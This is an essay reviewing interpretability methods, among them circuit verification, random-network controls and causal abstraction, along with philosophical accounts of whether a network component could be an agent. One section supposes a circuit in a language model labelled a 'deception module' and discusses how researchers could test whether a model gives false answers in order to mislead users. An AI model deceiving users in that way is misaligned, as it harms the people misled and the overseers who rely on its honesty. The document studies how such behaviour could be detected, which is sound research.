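All of these tests use a finite sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit stays close to the full network over a continuous range of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount. Formally, for every z in the region Z,

$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta$$

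where f_C is the circuit's output, with the removed parts fixed, f_G is the full network's output and δ is the tolerance. They place a copy of the circuit beside the network, feed both the same input and use a program called a verifier to rule out any input in Z that would push the outputs further apart than δ. A similar construction covers the choice of replacement values, by checking every value that the removed parts could take across a range of inputs.

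In a network that reads handwritten digits, only 19% of the circuits that looked faithful on sampled inputs stayed within the tolerance across the whole region. In a network that classifies small photographs, 47% did. All the circuits found by the provable method stayed within it by design, and they were only slightly larger, averaging about 16 neurons instead of 13 for the digits. The provable method took about ten minutes per circuit for the digits and fifty for the photographs, while sampling took less than a second.

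The team also uses a toy network with six parts to distinguish several kinds of minimality. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of its parts are 1, and the parts are arranged so that the output always equals x₂, the second of two inputs. One part carries x₂ and two others each carry x₁. These three parts form a working circuit because the two copies of x₁ cancel. The circuit is "locally minimal" because removing any single part breaks it, but it still works if both copies of x₁ are removed. Shi and colleagues' minimality test removes one edge at a time, so it could fail to detect a redundant pair like this.

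A circuit is "subset-minimal" if removing any group of its parts would make it unfaithful, and "cardinally minimal" if no faithful circuit is smaller. Hadad and colleagues show that removing parts one at a time produces a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. They also show that their combined guarantees for inputs and replacement values have this property under certain conditions.

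These proofs concern small vision networks, in which the parts are single neurons or image filters. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models. Even a complete proof would establish only that the circuit and the network agree to within δ over the chosen region, so someone would still have to work out what the circuit computes there.

### Dead salmon and random networks

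In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many tiny regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. The equivalent of the dead fish is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper reports an experiment in which a randomised copy of BERT, an older language model, was given 300 film reviews. Parts of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but other cases are harder to dismiss. Maps of the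 pixels behind an image classifier's decision can still look sensible after researchers randomise its weights. Searches for interpretable features have succeeded in random language models, as have searches for circuits in small random networks. Methods that match a network to a proposed algorithm can succeed on random networks in general.

A search may well find a small circuit that reproduces a random network's behaviour, because a random network still computes something and some of its parts matter more than others. Comparing a circuit with random circuits in the same trained model wouldn't reveal this weakness in the search method, because the comparison tests only the choice of parts.

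The paper's remedy is to run the entire analysis on randomised networks as well. Let T be how well the explanation fits the trained network, for example a probe's accuracy, and let T₁ to T_B be the results for B randomised versions. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 out of 100 randomised networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

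Much of the apparent evidence disappeared when probes on BERT were compared with probes on 100 randomised versions of it. Probes for sentiment did much better than random guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. Much of this information is already present in the vectors that stand for individual words, and random layers preserve it.

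Another finding held up better. Researchers had trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations as it read their names. In the 160-million-weight Pythia model, the word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the vectors passed through layers with random weights. The figure was higher with the trained layers than with the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was well beyond chance. The model seems to learn something about where places are, but much less than the probe's raw accuracy suggests.

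The paper calls beating a fully random network "a low bar". Researchers can also randomise only some layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained copy of the model, and each comparison rules out a different explanation. To show that component S in the maze network finds routes, for example, researchers might compare that network with one that had learned another task in the same mazes. The paper recommends that researchers report which alternatives they tested, how uncertain the result is and which explanations remain open.

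### Functions and mental words

The paper also lists a kind of error that more data cannot fix, which is measuring a different quantity from the one the claim is about. Its example is treating what a probe can read from a network as what the network computes. Researchers can easily make the same error when they apply mental labels to a sub-network.

Suppose researchers collect prompts that a language model answers falsely, score how strongly it prefers the false answer to the true one, and find a circuit that they call "the deception module". If the circuit is faithful, complete and minimal, and beats random circuits and random networks, they have good evidence that it produces the false answers to these prompts. But the score is the same whether the model gives a false answer because its training text contained a mistake, because it is writing lines for a dishonest character in a story,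 or because the answer would mislead the user.

Like the tests for modules, these tests would not show that a component has aims, because none of them tests for agency. A test of "deception" would have to compare false answers that the model gives for different reasons. If the circuit mattered just as much for honest mistakes and fiction, "false-answer circuit" would be a better name. If it mattered only when the model had the correct answer available and a false one would mislead the user, the case for calling it "deception" would be stronger. Researchers would still have to say whether the model uses the circuit to deceive or the circuit itself deceives.

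## Can one network be divided and labelled in more than one way?

Several different circuits in a network may each reproduce its behaviour perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched small networks for such circuits. They found 85 in a network with two hidden layers of three units that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The circuits had an average of about 536 possible interpretations each, so even researchers who agreed on the circuit could have disagreed about what its units did.

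There are several ways to compute XOR. One method checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then answers 1 if only the first check is true. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then answers 1 if either check is true. Researchers can also label the same method in different ways. If a unit is strongly active only when both inputs are 1, they can treat high activation as "true" and label the unit "both", or treat low activation as "true" and label it "not both", as long as they adjust the later labels to match.

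Méloux and colleagues also found multiple circuits on a richer task than XOR, which has only four possible inputs. They found 3,209 in a network trained on images of handwritten digits.

In these searches, researchers began with a circuit and then asked what it computed. They can also begin with an algorithm, such as a planner, and look for it in the network. They then need a standard for deciding whether they have found it.

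### Swapping an intermediate value

Causal abstraction is the usual standard for deciding whether a network implements an algorithm. A network meets it if interventions on its activations have the same effects as corresponding interventions on the algorithm's variables.

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers. It might compute (a + b) + c, with s = a + b as an intermediate value, or a + (b + c), with t = b + c. Both algorithms always give the same total, so we can't distinguish them by the network's ordinary outputs.

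Swapping an intermediate value between runs can distinguish the two algorithms. Both give 6 on the input (1, 2, 3) and 8 on (5, 1, 2). In the first algorithm, s is 6 on (5, 1, 2), and inserting that value into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives 6 + 3 = 9. In the second algorithm, t is 3 on (5, 1, 2), and inserting that value gives 1 + 3 = 4. Researchers can do the same to the network by recording the activations they think hold s on (5, 1, 2) and inserting them while the network processes (1, 2, 3). If the network then outputs 9, the result supports the first algorithm.

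This is activation patching with a precise prediction attached, and researchers call it an interchange intervention. They repeat it for many pairs of inputs and compute the interchange-intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

If the network gives the algorithm's answer after 93 swaps out of 100, the accuracy is 93%. On a yes-or-no task, guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

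The intermediate value may be spread across several units. Suppose two units hold h₁ = s + c and h₂ = s − c, and the network outputs h₁. Neither unit holds s by itself, but half their sum equals s. On the input (1, 2, 3), s and c are both 3, so the units hold (6, 0). To change s to 6 and leave c alone, researchers have to change both units, to (9, 3). The network then outputs 9.

An alignment map φ does this translation. It turns a layer's activations h into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables, and it is reversible, so researchers can make the swap in the new coordinates and translate the result back:

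$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h))\big)$$

In the example, rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees and rescaling them is enough. For a real network, nobody knows the map in advance, so researchers train one. They adjust φ until swaps on a set of training examples produce the algorithm's answers, then measure the accuracy on new examples.

Méloux and colleagues also used this approach to match two candidate algorithms to the XOR network, and found 159 minimal mappings that fitted perfectly.

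### What an unrestricted map can do

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any reversible function at all. They proved that a perfect alignment then exists between any algorithm and any network, given five assumptions:

- It is possible to list all the inputs, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
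- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs never produce the same activations.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that would make the network give it.
- The network is wide and deep enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The last assumption limits "any algorithm" to algorithms that give the same answers as the network when nobody interferes with either. The theorem therefore implies that every network that adds three numbers correctly, and meets the other assumptions, implements both (a + b) + c and a + (b + c), but it doesn't imply that such a network also plays chess.

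The proof relies almost entirely on the map φ and hardly at all on how the network itself adds. Because no layer loses information, φ can encode the entire input in each new coordinate. The coordinate labelled s then encodes all of (5, 1, 2), which is enough to work out that s is 6. When researchers swap this coordinate into the run on (1, 2, 3), they create a combination of codes that never occurs when the network runs normally. The map has to turn that combination back into activations, which can be any that ordinary inputs don't already produce. One map can therefore produce activations that make the network output 9, while a different map can produce activations that make it output 4, in which case the other algorithm fits perfectly.

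Such a map could be too complicated to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of varying complexity. One experiment used a network with three layers of 16 units that had learned "hierarchical equality". The network receives four items and outputs whether the relation between the first two (same or different) matches the relation between the last two. One proposed algorithm compares each pair separately and then compares the results. With linear maps, the accuracy for this algorithm fell substantially at the third layer, which might suggest that the comparisons take place earlier. With non-linear maps, the accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so the apparent location depended on the choice of map. The most complex map also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

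The results were starker for language models, in tests on Pythia models with between 31 and 410 million weights. In the indirect-object task, the model has to name the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the first or the second person named does the giving. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. These models couldn't do the task, so the map must have supplied much of the solution itself. Their failure at the task also made the fifth assumption false, so the theorem didn't guarantee that a map existed.

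Training reduced how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the random starting point onwards, but one- and two-layer maps became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps came close only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. So finding a map that works is weak evidence about the model, though the evidence is better if the map is simple.

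A further test distinguished the random model from the trained one more sharply. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new, but the names in them had appeared in the maps' training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on entirely new names, even complex maps failed on the random 410-million-weight model. On the trained model, a non-linear map was still perfect and a linear one did reasonably well. The maps for the random model had probably learned something about particular names that didn't apply to others.

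Some maps that exist in theory are also hard to learn. For one hierarchical equality algorithm, which stores the first item unchanged and does everything else in a single step, no map got much above 50% on new examples. When trained on 1,000 examples instead of 1.28 million, a non-linear map fit over 99% of them, so it could memorise a small set but apparently lacked the capacity for a general solution. The theorem is therefore less of a problem in practice, since researchers won't always find an alignment for whatever algorithm they propose. However, a failed search is only modest evidence that the algorithm is absent.

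### The same problem in philosophy

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, trace a version of this argument back decades to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that simple theories of computation make it trivial to implement a computation. On such a theory, a physical system runs a program if we can match the system's states to the program's states in the right order. Suppose a program goes from state A to state B and back to A, and a rock warming in the sun passes through three slightly different temperatures. If we label the first and third temperatures "A" and the second "B", the rock counts as running the program.

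David Chalmers replied that a program has more structure than a sequence of labels. Its state has several components, and a system that implements it needs a separate part for each one. Those parts must affect each other as the components do, including in situations that never arise. The labels for the rock cover only what did happen, not what the rock would have done next if the program had been in a different state.

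Causal abstraction does not by itself avoid this problem. Its interchange interventions test exactly this kind of "what if", but a sufficiently flexible map can pass all these tests as well. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem proved by Sutter's team as an even stronger triviality argument than the originals. It is weaker in another respect, because it still requires the network to solve the task, while the original arguments apply even to a rock.

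Researchers need to allow some translation between components and units, and have to decide how much. One could try to defend Chalmers's reply by requiring each component to match its own set of units, but that would rule out the adding network with s + c in one unit and s − c in the other, as well as the strange maps. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on hierarchical equality in which researchers couldn't match the algorithm's variables to sets of units, but found them after applying a rotation.

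### Are the limits on the map principled?

Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of allowed maps. They are inclined to accept even the most permissive class, because any successful map gives researchers control over the network. For any hypothetical change to the algorithm, researchers can use the map to find a change to the network that would have the same effect. But Geiger and colleagues deny that every implementation in this sense is a good explanation.

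They illustrate the worry with a simple circuit for hierarchical equality. One part, D₁, checks whether the first pair of items match, and another, D₂, computes the final answer from all four items in one step. The circuit outputs D₂. Nothing depends on D₁, and no part checks the second pair separately. But we can define a new variable that is 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 when they differ, which always indicates whether the second pair match. Under that translation, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. However, to imitate a change to the first comparison, researchers have to replace the rule that D₂ follows as well as the value of D₁, so they are partly building the algorithm rather than finding it.

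Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should help predict what the system will do in untried cases, and perhaps after more training. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, we would expect the child to solve it with arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. The explanation supports that prediction only if arrows lead to the same internal states that shapes and faces did. A contrived map gives no reason to expect that they will. Geiger and colleagues cite a study of language models in which variables found with linear maps helped predict performance on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

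This gives researchers a principled reason to require that a map generalise, since a map that has merely stored answers for the training examples should fail on sufficiently different ones. The result depends heavily on the choice of test examples. In the experiment with names, the maps for random models generalised to new sentences but failed on new names. A good test therefore changes details that the algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as people's names.

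The case for allowing only linear maps is weaker. If a later part of the network can read a variable with a simple weighted sum, it seems more plausible that the network uses it. Geiger and colleagues also know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. But most researchers have searched with linear methods, which would tend to miss such cases. And some smaller recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size, so no linear map separates the two properly.

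Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the intuition that linear maps are more trustworthy. In their experiments, linear maps sometimes achieved a higher interchange accuracy than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even linear maps may learn part of the solution. Researchers had a similar dispute about probes, because a powerful probe can memorise what it is supposed to detect. They never settled how complex a probe should be. For now, linearity seems to be a convenient limit with some evidence behind it. Reporting the accuracy for a range of maps, from simple to complex, would be more informative than picking one in advance.

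### Looking for a planner

Suppose researchers propose that component S in the maze network compares the lengths of two routes and outputs the shorter one. In one maze, the left route takes 5 steps and the right route takes 8, so S outputs the left route. In another maze, the left route takes 12 steps. If the researchers take the activations that supposedly hold this length and insert them into the network while it processes the first maze, S should switch to the right route.

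If S does switch, the result would barely favour a planner over a memorised table when the map is flexible enough, because a table that passed on the same routes might also appear to switch.

A successful mapping is much better evidence if the map is simple, if it works on maze layouts that the researchers did not use to train it, and if the same procedure fails on random networks and other controls. A simple map has less room to store the answers, and together the three conditions make a memorised table a much less likely explanation.

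Even then, S could be a distance map instead of a planner. The number a distance map stores for the first square on the left differs from the length of the left route by only one step, so both hypotheses predict that S will switch. To distinguish them, the researchers would need a swap for which the hypotheses predict different results, such as replacing the last few squares of a route with others while keeping its length the same. If S lays out whole routes, this should change the route it passes on. A distance map stores no routes, so the researchers would have nothing to swap.

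Several mappings might survive all these tests. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters, since someone who only wants to predict and control a network may not need a unique explanation. Whether it matters for deciding if S plans depends on how the surviving mappings differ. If they all include a stage that compares routes, we can conclude that S compares routes even if we don't know which units store the lengths. If some describe a planner and others describe a table, we can't tell whether S plans.

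Claims about where an agent is located are more vulnerable to this ambiguity than claims about what a network computes. All 85 circuits in the small network compute XOR, so we don't have to choose between them to know that the network computes XOR. But someone who claims that part of a network is an agent has to say where that part ends, and many boundaries may pass the tests.

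## What would make a component an agent rather than a mechanism?

Cognitive scientists often describe parts of the brain with words we otherwise use for people. *Personal/Subpersonal Distinction* (Drayson, 2024) gives the examples of a brain region that "recognises" faces, neurons that "prefer" a certain frequency and an early visual system that "judges" depth. People who study neural networks do the same when they write that one part detects edges and another decides where to go. "Component S wants to reach the corner" may be harmless shorthand for something S does. Anyone who means it literally has to explain what wanting requires and how part of a network could meet those requirements.

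### Explaining intelligence with less intelligent parts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made fun of an explanation of how we tie our shoes in which a little man in the head follows a rulebook. The little man, or homunculus, already has the ability we wanted to explain, and explaining his ability would require another little man.

In 1961 the psychologist Fred Attneave pointed out that homunculi don't lead to this regress if there are several of them and each can do less than the person (Drayson 2012, *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*). Fodor, Daniel Dennett and William Lycan developed this idea into what philosophers call homuncular functionalism. Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, identifies three conditions that an explanation of this kind must meet: the abilities of the parts must differ from the ability of the whole, they must be simpler, and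 the breakdown must continue until the last parts need no intelligence. Dennett's example is a researcher who wants a computer to understand questions in English. The researcher divides this into smaller problems, such as recognising a question and telling subjects from predicates, and divides those again until the remaining tasks are obviously mechanical.

Explaining the maze network's ability by saying that S "finds the way out" only moves that ability into S. A better explanation might be that one part of S proposes routes, another counts their steps, and a third does something that takes no intelligence, picking the smaller of two numbers. Homuncular functionalists want to explain people in this way too, so successfully explaining S like this wouldn't count against its being an agent.

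### Persons and their parts

In 1969 Dennett distinguished personal from subpersonal explanations. Saying that a man took his umbrella because he thought it would rain is a personal explanation. A subpersonal explanation explains a person's ability by the abilities of their parts. For example, psychologists explain mental arithmetic by one system that rehearses sounds and another that handles visual information. Drayson compares the distinction to the difference between asking why a window broke when it did (someone threw a stone) and asking why glass shatters the way it does (its molecular structure).

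Drayson argues that the personal/subpersonal distinction is between kinds of explanation, not kinds of state. If so, calling S "subpersonal" means that we are explaining the network through its parts, and leaves open what S is. Many philosophers use the word differently, for states such as those in early vision. The visual system detects edges from light intensities, but we have no beliefs about the equations behind this and can't use them in our reasoning. In 1978 Stephen Stich called such isolated states "subdoxastic", meaning roughly "below belief".

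We can also use a state's integration with the rest of the system to decide whose state it is. Drayson notes that we credit someone with the belief that oranges aren't green if they never pick an orange when asked for green fruit, even if they have never thought about the colour of oranges. By this standard, a target in the maze network belongs to the network if it guides the network's behaviour generally. It would be more natural to assign the target to S if it affected only what S did, while the rest of the network worked towards the exit.

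### Is it a mistake to say that a part decides?

Max Bennett and Peter Hacker argued in 2003 that neuroscientists commit a "mereological fallacy" when they ascribe to the brain psychological attributes, such as deciding, that belong only to a whole living animal. In their view, "the brain decides" is nonsense rather than false, because of what "decides" means. Similarly, a choir can sing in harmony, but it makes no sense to say that one soprano singing one note does.

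This charge differs from Fodor's. Drayson points out that the homunculus fallacy is a mistake about explanation, while the mereological fallacy is a misuse of words. Even if it makes sense to say that a part decides, saying so may explain nothing.

Dennett replied that parts of the brain do things so similar to guessing and deciding that we may extend those words to them. On his view, the parts have only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of the abilities. Figdor thinks this concedes too much, because a part can literally share an ability with the whole. Planets and the nuclei of their atoms both rotate, and physicists don't say that the nuclei only quasi-rotate. We can apply the word at both scales because we know rotation from everyday life and equations define what counts as rotating.

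Figdor argues that mathematical models are beginning to do the same for psychological words. In the drift-diffusion model of simple decisions, evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold and triggers a response. The model captures how people trade speed for accuracy when reporting whether a blurry picture shows a house or a face. Researchers have also used it to study decisions in fruit flies. Nobody could know beforehand that it would fit flies, and in principle someone could test whether it fits a part of a brain.

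This seems a good reply to a blanket ban, but it doesn't justify any particular description of a part. Figdor acknowledges that a model's success in a new domain doesn't guarantee that the words attached to it keep their meaning. A component that accumulates evidence up to a threshold might also literally decide, in the model's sense, between two pictures without having any preference about what happens next.

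### When talk of goals earns its place

Dennett's test for whether a system has beliefs and desires is whether attributing them helps to predict what it does, an approach he calls the intentional stance. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* compares a chess program with a pocket calculator. We can often predict the chess program better by assuming that it is trying to capture the queen. Assuming that the calculator is trying to get the sum right doesn't help us predict it, because the calculator doesn't seek out or maintain any state.

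Critics have complained that this makes goals a mere convenience for the observer. Dennett replies that goals are real patterns in behaviour, which let us predict a complicated system without tracking every process inside it. But some things we can define are useless. *Real Patterns* gives the example of Dennett's "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, which is as well defined as a centre of gravity but has no use in science.

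Positing an agent inside a network could easily restate a behaviour without explaining it, because any behaviour can be attributed to a part that wants it. Whether the network turns left or stops, one can say that some part of it wanted to. Molière mocked doctors for the same move when they explained a sleeping potion by its "dormitive virtue", meaning its power to cause sleep.

To avoid this, a hypothesis about an agent has to rule out some behavior. "S aims for the top-right corner" would be wrong if S kept repeating its old moves after researchers blocked the usual path. Someone who responds to that result by saying that S must have wanted to hit the wall has a hypothesis that no result could contradict.

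If S is a memorised table, attributing a goal to it predicts its moves only in familiar mazes, where the table predicts them just as well. If S pursues the corner, attributing that goal also predicts its moves in new mazes, so S passes. But a distance map anchored to the corner passes too. Dennett could accept this, since on his view no deeper fact about S is needed. Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for the role Dennett gives it, and that Dennett avoids discussing how beliefs and desires relate to more physical levels.

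Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to compute the interpretation. For S, such a program would read a target and a choice of route from S's activations. The restriction to simple alignment maps has a similar purpose.

### Representations that cause behaviour by their content

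Fred Dretske defined action as behaviour governed by thought. The thought has to cause the behaviour because of what it represents. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out three conditions from Dretske's work for a type of output to be an action:

- The system has internal states that are correlated with some feature of its environment.
- The system learns to produce that type of output when it is in those states.
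- It learns this partly because the states are correlated with the feature.

For example, a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. A visual state that occurs when red pellets are in view then comes to trigger pecking because it indicates red pellets, so what the state represents helps explain why the bird pecks.

Dennett objected that it is unclear why the link has to come from learning instead of evolution or design. The easy answer is that otherwise thermostats would be agents, and so would a plant that changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying but grants the requirement. Butlin's own objection is that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also meets the conditions, even though it doesn't seem to pursue anything. When given an image of a panda, AlexNet enters a state correlated with pandas, and training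 has connected this state to the label "panda" because of that correlation.

The same problem arises for S. All four hypotheses could satisfy the conditions, including the memorised table, because training could connect states that track the network's position to moves that worked there. So this criterion may exclude a hand-written component, but it can't distinguish a trained table from a trained planner. Also, a component in these examples often corresponds to the bird's visual state, and the agent is the system whose behaviour that state guides.

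### Systems that keep themselves going

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) starts from living things and requires an agent to have three properties. Its own processes mark it off from its surroundings (individuality). It is an active source of its interaction with the environment (interactional asymmetry). It regulates this interaction according to norms that come from its own organisation (normativity).

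A cell undergoing passive osmosis fails the second condition, because it merely undergoes a physical process. So does a kitten whose mother warms it, since the mother does the work. A person with Parkinson's tremors is the source of the movements, but the tremors fail the third condition because they don't serve any of the person's own norms. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions, because it constantly rebuilds itself, moves itself, and will die if it keeps moving the wrong way.

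Barandiaran and colleagues also express the second condition mathematically. If A is the state of the system and E the state of its environment, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = F_Q(A,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(A,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(A)$$

The first two equations are symmetrical because each side affects the other under a set of conditions Q. The third adds the asymmetry because, over some period T, the system changes p, one of those conditions. A diver in mid-air is as subject to gravity as someone who has fallen off a cliff, but the diver's own movements caused the change from standing on the ground to falling.

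S does not meet the individuality criterion, because the researchers drew its boundary and nothing S does keeps it in existence. The training procedure preserves weights that lead to good scores, but S takes no part in preserving them, so this does not show that S has something at stake during training.

Requiring an agent to maintain itself is arguably too strict. If S pursued a target, anticipated obstacles and found ways round them, people would have good reason to ask what its goal was, whether or not it maintained itself. Dung argues that an account of agency shouldn't exclude artificial systems from the start, because an account that does so can't describe the differences between them. Barandiaran and colleagues don't quite exclude them, since they allow the self-sustaining processes to be patterns of brain activity or social habits instead of chemical reactions. But they require the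 processes to sustain one another, and Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still bases agency on autonomous systems far from equilibrium.

### Learning from consequences

Butlin wants a criterion that reinforcement learners meet and image classifiers don't. In supervised learning, which produced the image classifier AlexNet, the system receives the correct answer for each input, and its output doesn't affect the next input. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a reward, and its action helps determine its next input. To do well, it sometimes has to choose an action that brings no immediate reward but leads to more reward later.

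A common method, Q-learning, estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

where R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. In a maze, a step might earn nothing but lead to a square from which the best move has an estimated value of 10. If γ is 0.9 and the current estimate for the step is 4, the error is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, so the estimate goes up. Over many attempts, credit for reaching the exit spreads back to the moves that led there.

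On Butlin's account, a system is an agent if and only if it learned to produce some of its outputs selectively, through a learning process that was sensitive to instrumental value. Such a process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and works to increase some kind of feedback over whole episodes. A robot programmed with the right moves for one maze is not an agent, because it learned nothing. A language model that has only learned to predict the next word is not an agent either, because its outputs in training don't affect its later inputs. Dung, by contrast, would ascribe the goal of accurate prediction to such a model if it were sufficiently complex, because doing so helps us predict its behavior.

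On Butlin's account, a reinforcement learner is an agent, but a second network trained by supervised learning to imitate it exactly is not, even if the two would behave identically in every situation. This is the account's most awkward consequence, because many people will find it hard to believe that agency depends on training history. Butlin responds that accounts based on what happens at the moment of choice have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from a network that learned to play Atari games by Q-learning, since neither does much reasoning before producing an output.

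If the maze network learned by reinforcement, Butlin would count the whole network as an agent, but he would not count S as one. He assigns goals to whole systems because only whole systems interact with an environment over an episode. The goal he assigns is also just greater reward, so we can't use his account to determine whether a network that earned its reward by reaching the top-right corner now aims for the corner or the exit.

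### Agency in degrees

Dung doesn't look for a single dividing line, and instead describes a system's agency along five dimensions:

- goal-directedness, which at its minimum is just what the intentional stance picks out;
- autonomy, or starting its own activity and relying on what it has learned;
- efficacy, or affecting the world without someone else's help;
- planning, which requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value;
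- intentionality, or acting for reasons.

A system with no goal-directedness at all is not an agent. The account is deliberately silent on consciousness.

A more demanding form of goal-directedness requires a system to represent how good each outcome is separately from which actions lead to it, and to combine the two when it chooses. In habitual control, the system has learned only which actions tend to be rewarded. Psychologists distinguish these in animals by making a food unattractive and checking whether the animal immediately stops working for it. Researchers could test S similarly by changing only its stored target. S should choose new routes at once if it combines a target with knowledge of where moves lead, but it would need more training if it has learned only which moves tend to be rewarded.

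Whether a system like this acts for reasons is disputed. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that it may be reasonable to say that reinforcement learners act for reasons if they use a model of their environment to search ahead. Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control. If it were enough, calculations in the motor areas of a person's brain might count as the person's intentional actions, although the person can neither reflect on them nor experience them. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, but leaves open whether less demanding conditions could also be enough.

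As a planner, S could therefore score well on planning and goal-directed control, but its autonomy and efficacy would be low because it runs only when the network runs and affects the maze only through other parts. Dung's approach shows two people who disagree about whether such a profile is enough for agency what they disagree about. A possible objection is that it doesn't settle their disagreement.

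Two recent proposals focus on other features. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies agency with the ability to model the counterfactual outcomes of one's actions, an ability that a planner could have but a memorised table would not. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require beliefs and desires, rational action that follows from a model of the world, and "explainability", meaning that one can trace an action causally. An opaque component could still meet this last condition, because an action can be traceable even if nobody has traced it yet.

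### Three test cases

The table compares a thermostat, an edge detector inside a trained image classifier, and a route planner. The planner is S under the third hypothesis. It is part of a network trained by reinforcement learning and gets its destination from elsewhere in that network.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Edge detector | Route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk of goals predicts what simpler descriptions miss | Hardly; its switching rule predicts as much | No | Yes, if it finds good routes in unfamiliar mazes |
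| Learned states cause behaviour because of what they represent | No; its maker set up the link | It supplies such a state to the classifier | Yes, if training linked its internal states to its choices |
| It maintains itself and regulates its interactions accordingly | No | No | No |
| It learned to choose outputs for their later consequences | No; it doesn't learn | No | Not by itself, though the whole network did |
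| Profile on the five dimensions | Minimal goal-directedness at most | None | Planning, and perhaps goal-directed control |

The thermostat and the planner differ mainly in how much mentioning a goal helps us describe what they do. "It turns the heating on below 20 degrees" covers everything the thermostat does. A similar rule for the planner would have to list a route for every possible maze.

### Having a function, serving a goal and having a goal

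On a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology, the function of a body part is whatever past effect explains why natural selection kept it. The heart's function is to pump blood. It can do this well or badly, but it isn't an agent. Butlin extends this view to training, which keeps combinations of weights that have the right effects. But something can persist because of an effect that is not its function. A leaking hose may stay unrepaired because the fumes poison whoever comes to fix it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function.

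A component can also serve an agent's goal without having a goal of its own. The cheese-tracking channels that Mini and colleagues found in a maze-solving network may be an example.

These standards can conflict. If training kept S because it led the network to the exit, then leading the network to the exit is plausibly S's function. In a new maze with the exit at the bottom left, S might skilfully steer the network to the top-right corner. S would then be malfunctioning, and also failing to serve the network if the network's goal was to reach the exit. But if S's own goal is to reach the corner, it would be achieving that goal. A broken planner would also malfunction, but it wouldn't steer the network to the same wrong place from different starting points.

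### What a part can do inside a whole

A component could meet several of these criteria while remaining part of something larger. S could model where moves lead, choose routes by their outcomes, and contain states that cause its outputs because of what they represent. Describing S as having goals could also predict its outputs better than any simpler description.

Other criteria seem to apply only to whole systems. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a subsystem acting as a central controller can't be what regulates an agent, because it would impose a fixed norm on the system from outside. On their view, the norm has to come from the system's overall organisation. Dung's efficacy criterion is also hard for a component to meet if it can act only through other parts, and reflecting on one's reasons seems to require access to much of what the system represents.

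But a whole can be part of something else. Barandiaran and colleagues expect most natural agents to involve several nested self-maintaining systems, such as metabolism and the immune system. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that their approach can show that groups of people, and systems that combine people with machines, are autonomous agents. If that is right, a person is an agent inside a larger agent. On this view, S is excluded because it doesn't maintain itself, not because it is a part.

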